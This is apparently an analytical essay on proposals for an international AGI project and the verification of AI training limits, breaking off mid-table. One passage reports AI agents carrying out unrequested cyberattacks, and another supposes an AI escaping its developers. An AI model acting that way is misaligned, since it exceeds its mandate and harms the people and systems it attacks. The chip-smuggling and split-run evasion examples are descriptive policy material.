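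In Bostrom's example, an American company sells shares that all carry a claim on profits but different numbers of votes. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or a thousand votes might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and the company could reserve some of the most powerful shares for key parties. A cap of perhaps 20% would limit any one country's stake. The US government could still block unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models.

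Investors would need protection in case Washington broke its promise. The company could put data centres and model weights abroad, so that no one government could seize everything. Bostrom also suggests fitting the data centres with remote off switches and giving each of several countries a cryptographic key. The data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages, so only a large enough group could shut the company down.

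Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from zero, when everyone has an equal share, to one, when one person has everything. If Americans owned a project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

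That advantage is narrow and has little bearing on an international cluster. A facility that everyone in the world owned equally would score zero. Bostrom accepts that a UN project could in principle be more inclusive, but doubts that the people who now hold power and money would support one.

The paper also has practical objections to a "CERN for AGI". Such a project would need enormous public funding and could take a long time to set up. It would struggle to prevent espionage, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. It would not stop companies or governments from competing unless they also signed a binding agreement. Bostrom asks why governments couldn't give the monopoly to a widely owned company instead, if politics had changed enough to make that agreement possible.

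This challenge is fair because it compares the two plans under the same political conditions. The best answer, which Bostrom partly concedes, is that China might close its own programmes in favour of an intergovernmental project but refuse to do so for an American company, even one in which it could buy shares. Other governments might also object to a company whose profits the United States could tax.

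Open investment could involve one developer or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better. The paper gives an argument for a single company that MAGIC's supporters would recognise, which is that a leader with no close rivals can slow down while its safety team catches up. Open investment offers an alternative to the cluster's ownership in either case, but it avoids the cluster's monopoly only if there are several companies.

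That version does not solve the original problem. As Bostrom points out, a company that turns down a profitable but harmful product may leave the market to another. Shareholding would not end the rivalry between states either. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and votes, but the United States could still restrict access to the strongest models for security reasons. Bostrom accepts that, at present, this much participation would not make America's rivals abandon their own efforts, though it might make those efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent.

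Regulation might also be too slow if capabilities rose very quickly. Bostrom expects officials would then need to work closely with the company, perhaps from inside it or through a formal partnership. But closer cooperation would make the company less of a check on the government's power.

The cluster's supporters rely on rivalry within the project to guard against concentration of power. Forethought expects each member of a coalition to fear domination by the others and so insist on safeguards. Under its plan, if engineers can make it work, nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. Forethought adds that a monopoly could ban especially dangerous uses and favour less militarily valuable ones, which would be difficult for a developer with close competitors.

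I would trust a technical lock more than a written promise, but neither replaces an independent competitor.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a middle course in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Countries would begin with stronger domestic rules. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier training run before starting it, and might eventually need permission to train a model and to release it. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

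These three institutions would let several companies carry on under supervision. The fourth, the US-led partnership of allies for frontier training, would begin with a pilot project and grow if the results justified more money. In later phases, it would take in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield's path could therefore end in something close to an exclusive cluster, but governments would not have to commit to one at the start.

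Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, and Belfield argues that the supply chain makes controlling chips more practical than controlling nuclear materials. Each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered sites, a weakness the cluster shares.

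Someone who expects superintelligence soon would object that Belfield's institutions might take years or decades to build. Licensing could produce a pause if every government refused at the same time to permit the next round of training, but each would have to hold back its own companies and trust the others to do the same. A cluster would replace those separate decisions with one, but governments would first have to make the harder decision to give up their own projects.

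### A shared facility without a monopoly

An open facility avoids most of these political difficulties because a few countries could pay for the computers and staff without everyone else joining. Chatham House, a London think tank, says a CERN-like body for AI would need data centres, laboratories, secure funding, and people to manage relations with companies and governments. An open facility could bring in researchers from countries that lack computing resources, and its computers could be useful to them even if they were well behind the frontier.

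The more ambitious version is for countries that fear dependence on the United States and China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call them "bridge powers": countries with substantial talent and resources for AI but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint in November 2025, and its authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. (Adrien Abecassis, named first, is not the Abecassis of MIRI's draft agreement.)

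Abecassis and colleagues argue that if these countries adopt American or Chinese systems, the suppliers could copy sensitive data, withhold the best models or cut off the service. If the countries avoid foreign systems, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models reduce the problem, but their licences can restrict military or commercial uses, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a joint project could keep these countries both competitive and independent.

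The economic argument for pooling is strong because training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. Members could share a training bill that none could comfortably pay alone, and specialise their own copies afterwards. Running costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Members could also share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it. The blueprint describes expert-labelled data as the most expensive kind to obtain.

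Costs have risen faster than Abecassis and colleagues projected in their blueprint. They expected the hardware for the leading computing cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. By mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had already cost about $35 billion. That figure covers a whole site, so it isn't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The entire three-year budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for its European "CERN for AI" would buy roughly one such site.

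Abecassis and colleagues do not think members need to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less and came fairly close to the frontier. They want the partnership to bet on new methods and on reliability. Industries that handle sensitive work might pay for a model they could trust and control, even if it wasn't the most capable. Building such a model seems a reasonable goal, and more achievable than leading the field.

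Their evidence on talent needs more caution. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries for American employers. The partnership would have to persuade them to come home, so it currently has fewer than 87 of these researchers.

Brundage would start with the existing leaders instead of the countries behind them. Companies and governments would first cooperate on chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by the most capable states. They would then work together on safety and agree on conditions for building more powerful systems. They would wait until after these steps to pool their resources and advance capabilities well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the results, often as weaker versions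 of the best models. Brundage puts security first because pooling everyone's best methods in an insecure place would make matters worse.

The project would not need a legal monopoly at first. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also promise to contribute only if enough others did. Brundage wants the project to become the clear leader eventually but leaves open whether competing with it would then be illegal.

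Even a small share of each company's compute would be enough to train a very large model. If the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated had each given 3% at the end of 2025, the project would have had about 184,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate in the European Commission's example, that would match Grok 4's training compute in about nine weeks. But the companies would have kept the other 97%, so the project could have trained such a model without gaining any lead over them.

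To address the fear of concentrated power, Brundage also proposes putting the machines in one project but spreading out the decisions about them. The public could help set rules for the models' behaviour, and the most serious decisions would need approval from a wider group. Some decision-makers might be chosen by lot, so that no company or country with a secret project of its own could use its votes to cause delay. Brundage admits that attempts to combine central facilities with broad control don't always succeed.

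Supporters of an exclusive cluster would say that their main aim is to make stopping possible, and that an open facility can't do this. The bridge powers' project shows the problem most clearly. Its members would join to escape dependency and weakness, and a long pause while American companies carried on would return them to both. Brundage's project could pause for longer if it had a large lead, but Brundage accepts that outsiders would still limit the length of the pause. Bostrom doubts that any version governments could now build would have a commanding lead.

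An open project could still be a step towards an exclusive one. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build their own AGI programme, an "Airbus for AGI", to persuade the United States to join an international project. The threat would be more believable if they had already started. But the plan could also go wrong, because the United States might speed up in response, and the new programme's staff and investors would have their own reasons to keep it going.

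### Questions that divide the four positions

If even a careful laboratory with no competitors couldn't learn to build superintelligence safely, the exemption for an international project is a mistake, however well governments design it.

Supporters of the cluster mostly fear a race in which no developer can stop without falling behind. Those who prefer several regulated companies are more afraid of a single developer whom nobody else can check, because they think a monopoly's safeguards would fail when its owners most wanted to break them.

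If governments can slow AI down by licensing separate developers, much of the case for putting the work in one place disappears. But licensing could fail if each government protects its own developers.

An open shared facility is better suited to letting more countries take part in the most advanced work than to restraining it. It could give researchers better machines and make smaller countries less dependent on others. But it would do little to slow anyone down, and it might add to the race if it reached the frontier.

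Finally, the United States and China might not give up their own projects. A complete ban and an exclusive cluster both require them to, while regulated companies and an open facility could go ahead regardless.

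## Whether governments and companies would agree

A government has reason to join an exclusive cluster only if it prefers membership to its best alternative. For the United States, the alternative is to keep racing from a strong position. Suppose that winning the race to AGI is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing. If American leaders put their chance of winning at 80%, racing is worth 80 to them, while a 52% stake in a joint project, as in Intelsat for AGI, is worth 52. If they also see a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster valued at −300, racing is worth only 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 300 = 42, and the joint project looks better. These numbers are made up, and the calculation favors the joint project by treating it as perfectly safe. But it shows that confidence in winning makes a deal harder to reach, while fear of losing control makes it easier.

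The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on what two rivals believe, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. Inspectors could help rivals who want to pause but don't trust each other, but they can do little if both would rather race. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

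### The United States

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would give up sole control of AGI and stop its companies from doing frontier training outside the project. In return, other countries would share the cost and help the project get priority access to advanced chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help build AGI if doing so would not leave the United States wholly dominant.

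The chips and the people look like better incentives than the money. Private investors currently pay for most American frontier training, so the US government would take on a new bill. If the nine founders alone paid for a $1 trillion training run in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $780 billion and the other eight would owe about $220 billion combined.

Forethought also lists threats that other countries could make. Those in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell the United States chips or the machines that make them, or could supply China instead. Others could bar their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. Forethought accepts that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe they are about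 to lose power for good. It adds that weak threats might be enough, since its plan would leave the United States in charge of most decisions. That reasoning doesn't apply to MAGIC, under which the United States would have to concede much more.

Agreement depends largely on what American leaders expect from AI. Forethought believes an international project is more likely if they think an intelligence explosion is a real possibility than if they see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. But it also believes they are more likely to hold the second view.

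Even the second case could work against a deal. Leaders who expected superintelligence but were confident they could control it would value winning more. In the example above, raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 without changing the loss from disaster makes racing worth 690 and the joint stake worth 520.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should first build a healthy lead, then give up some of it to work on safety and negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse to be intimidated, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They think a race carries three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could cause a possibly nuclear war, and humans could lose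 control of the winning system. Only the danger of losing control gives a leading country that is confident of winning a strong reason to share.

In September 2026, President Trump put the American lead in AI at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objects even to a domestic regulator, arguing that China would not accept the same constraints. A treaty that bound both countries would answer Sacks's objection, but not Trump's objection to sharing while ahead.

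### China

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the narrative of a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They warn that China might start racing if it came to believe this narrative.

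They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which suggests it isn't consistently racing either. That evidence has since weakened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

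If China isn't racing, it would give up less by accepting a limit on training, but it would also have less reason to pay for a place in someone else's AGI project. Intelsat for AGI offers it a poor place. If China stayed out and kept to the limit, its part of the equity reserved for countries in good standing would come to about 0.9%. It could join and buy more, but the founders' combined votes would just reach the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so China could not block anything they agreed on.

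*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. China can also threaten trade restrictions. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and in September 2026 the two governments were still negotiating over supplies.

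China is also building its own group of partners, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Access to American chips would be a weaker incentive for a country that expects to make its own.

### Chipmaking countries and other allies

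The most believable threat from the chipmaking countries is to sell more to China. American export controls work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree to harm their own companies' business in China, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) pointed out. Those companies would make money if that cooperation ended, but would lose a great deal by refusing to supply American customers.

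Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands has a stronger position because of ASML's lithography machines, but ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so Washington could retaliate.

In June 2026 the US government showed other allies how little say they have when it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity worries. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) says Washington didn't seriously consider the effect on its allies. This gives them a reason to want a share in a frontier project, but they might not want to join one in which the United States could make most decisions alone.

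Their alternative is to build a rival project, or at least threaten to. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The United States could also win members over one at a time, for instance by offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance. Leicht's doubts also apply to Forethought's threats, because Britain, Japan and South Korea are three of the eight founders meant to bargain with the United States.

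### The companies

An exclusive cluster would take away the leading developers' right to build their main product. A developer that expected to win the Intelsat for AGI contract might support the plan, but the others would have good reason to lobby against it or sue for compensation. Companies that mainly own data centres would lose less, at least under plans that do not restrict inference.

The companies say they want to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the proposals.

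This is support for limiting speed while every company stays in business. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan also includes tighter chip controls to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

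Even the modest version may be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

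The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case cites a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Supporters of a cluster would cite the same statement to show why companies can't slow down separately.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies needn't wait for one. The suit doesn't bring a shared facility or a limit any closer, and it makes a private agreement on either riskier. It is much less of an obstacle to a cluster that governments create, because Congress can exempt the cluster from antitrust law and companies are allowed to lobby together for a new law. The legal danger is greater for voluntary schemes like Brundage's. Companies often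 run joint research projects lawfully, but a promise to stop competing outside the project would be hard to defend.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States has proposed an international monopoly on a dangerous technology once before. In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for nuclear energy that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. The report argued that inspectors could never keep up with national nuclear plants that might switch from making power to making bombs. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do safer work under licence. Inspection would then be simpler, since any dangerous plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority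 would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

The AI plans use both ideas. A training limit makes any large training run outside the project a violation, whatever its purpose. Intelsat for AGI proposes spreading the project's data centres among the founders.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before doing so on 14 June 1946. Under his version, countries that broke the rules were certain to be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

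The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Every country would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and then arrange controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

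The Baruch Plan failed largely because of the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Without a veto, the Soviet Union also couldn't have blocked decisions by a UN majority friendly to Washington. It isn't clear that better terms would have worked, because in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

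China would have similar worries about Intelsat for AGI. It would have to stop frontier training while an organisation with an American majority trained the most powerful models yet, and then trust that organisation to keep its promises. Rendall and colleagues say that an international AI monopoly faces some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy, but they are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety. As a precedent, they note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

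Most of the differences between nuclear technology in 1946 and AI today make an AI monopoly harder to agree on. The American government owned the whole nuclear enterprise in 1946 and could offer to hand it over, whereas private companies own today's frontier models and data centres. Nuclear power was still years away, so countries would have given up few immediate benefits, but AI already has more than a billion users. The United States could also offer to give up its monopoly on the bomb, while in AI it has only a lead.

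One difference between AI and nuclear weapons could make agreement easier. A country that built a bomb in 1946 could expect to control it, so the danger came from other governments. If Rendall and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the winner of an AI race could be destroyed by its own invention. That would give rivals a common interest that Truman and Stalin did not have.

### Diplomacy and legislation in autumn 2026

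Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met twice that autumn. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The agreements did not move the two countries closer to a shared facility or a limit, and Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may train. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. It extends a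 November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. None of these would cap training or create a shared facility, but independent checks would be useful groundwork for a limit. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is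 represented only through the EU.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to limit AI development, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

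MAGIC sketches a route from domestic laws to a treaty, and a national ban could be the first step. A ban could also get in the way of a cluster. Half of Intelsat for AGI's computing power would be in the United States, so Congress would presumably have to exempt the project, since it would be building what the ban prohibits.

### Whether a crisis would change these positions

Supporters of a cluster can answer that today's politics won't last. Forethought worked out its plan in such detail partly in case an event suddenly changed political opinion. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a scenario in which the president calls an emergency meeting about AI and has to make critical decisions with no time for a process lasting several years. Officials would have to use whatever plans already existed.

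Opinion can move fast. In the summer of 2026, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* reported that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to become prime minister. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that by 30 November he was calling for an urgent international agreement, and that he told a parliamentary committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown. But he never suggested that Britain or anyone else should hand frontier training to a single project.

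In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The attacks did little damage, but they helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress. Trump responded to that call by dismissing the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". A worse crisis might have more effect on governments.

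The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a more hopeful example than the Baruch Plan. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance, and did not agree to limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. The quick agreements required no inspectors and left both arsenals intact, whereas an exclusive cluster would need inspectors and require countries to give up their own programmes.

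China may also draw a different lesson from that history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers took more than a decade after the crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Whether a crisis led governments to cooperate would depend as much on what it revealed as on its size. The bombing of Hiroshima led many Americans to support international control of nuclear weapons, but it also convinced Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own. If an AI system escaped its developers and caused great harm, the United States and China would both have reason to fear the next one. But if one country used AI to cripple the other's defences, leaders everywhere would see how much a country could gain by leading in AI. The victim's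 allies might then agree to pool their work in something like Intelsat for AGI, but the attacker would almost certainly stay outside.

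## Preventing large training runs outside the cluster

Even if governments agreed to an exclusive cluster, each would suspect the others of training in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight verification proposals by purpose. Some stop the owners of declared chips from misusing them, some keep new chips from going missing, and some find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared data centres to fail first as the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model falls.

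MIRI's draft agreement, one of the most detailed of these proposals, bans large training runs without exempting any laboratory. A ban that exempted a single shared cluster would need almost the same checks, because inspectors would still be looking for large runs at undeclared sites.

### The legal limit and the 16-chip rule

Under the draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² FLOP and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had agreed in writing. Scher and colleagues add a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

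A law against large training runs outside the cluster would stop most companies, because they employ too many people to break a well-known law quietly. Detecting violations would require separate measures. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a ban today.

Inspectors can't see a run's FLOP from outside a building, so the draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep unsupervised. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The number also fits the training limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run job achieves about half of that:

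16 chips × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Few people would wait even two years for a model that others would probably have overtaken by then.

The 16-chip rule does much less to protect the limit on further training. The same chips would reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. Someone could therefore break it without owning a cluster large enough to declare.

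### Supervising declared data centres

Cloud providers already collect data on their customers' computing use and network traffic, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A law requiring them to report it could reveal most large training runs on rented chips. It would miss developers that own their chips, and a customer might divide a run among several providers so that none of them saw all of it.

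Governments don't routinely learn the size of cloud customers' training runs, even if cloud companies already track it, as Hausenloy and colleagues assumed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented chips without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would require providers to check who their customers are.

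Renting from foreign clouds keeps a lot of computing out of view. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have access to foreign cloud computing equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That forecast came out before the US government tightened its rules on such rentals in November, so it may be too high.

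Inspectors can learn much more inside a declared data centre. Under MIRI's draft, they would have continuous access, along with tamper-proof cameras and meters on power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they ran, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the results. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

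A crude method, shutting down AI data centers outside the cluster, would work today. Inspectors can count chips and watch a power switch, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But shutdowns are expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems could be producing a lot of economic value or supporting critical services. Methods for blocking large training runs while allowing that work to continue are much less mature.

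The draft also provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious undeclared sites. A country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. However, every member of the agreement's Executive Council would have to consent to each inspection. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory.

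The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, does the opposite and lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. That rule wouldn't work in a council of two, but the draft could deny a country a vote on inspections of its own sites. A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other country could respond with its own intelligence work or with sanctions.

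Engineers could also build controls into the chips. A chip might report its location, stop working when its licence expired, or shut down on a remote command. These controls would reduce the need for inspectors, but they aren't ready for use against a determined government. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress by November 2025. They think fitting the controls to existing chips could take another one or two years. If serious work began now, the controls would be ready between late 2029 and late 2033.

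Changes to the chips' built-in software might make cruder controls possible within months. These would mostly constrain private owners, since a government could probably defeat them. Any owner could also refuse the update.

### Registering chips and stopping smuggling

Within 120 days of the draft agreement taking effect, each country would have to register its chip clusters with an international technical body. The register would record the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would have to update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They would also have to count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

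New chips are the easier part, because inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre. TSMC and ASML are well-known bottlenecks, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Under the draft, any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

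Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2, which nobody could have built unnoticed.

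American controls on chip exports to China show how a registry could fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with smuggling, as AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI says the men set up fake equipment to deceive auditors.

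Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* adds that they allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels from real Nvidia products to dummy servers. An inspector who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong. Checking the buyer's electricity supply would have been more useful, because officials say the company had nowhere near enough data-centre space for the servers it bought. A good registry would therefore compare the chips a site declares with the power it uses, and inspectors would occasionally test the machines.

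Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reported in October 2026 that US officials put the number above 115,000. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Working together, 115,000 chips as fast as H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours and match Grok 4's training compute in about 100 days. The chips are probably spread over many sites, since Bloomberg found operators in western China building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 chips in total.

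A worldwide registry ought to let fewer chips slip through than today's controls, which allow chips to move freely among many countries and then try to stop them at China's border. If China joined the agreement, its companies could also buy chips openly, so they would have less reason to smuggle them. But the registry would do little about chips that people had hidden before it began.

### Finding undeclared data centres

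Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into a fairly small building, but it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

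Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. There is little public research on the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found no published baseline assessment of the benefits and limits of satellite images for this purpose.

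How much small sites matter depends on the training limit. The table assumes that each chip achieves half of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in the calculation above. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | Infeasible |
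| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 63 years | Difficult |
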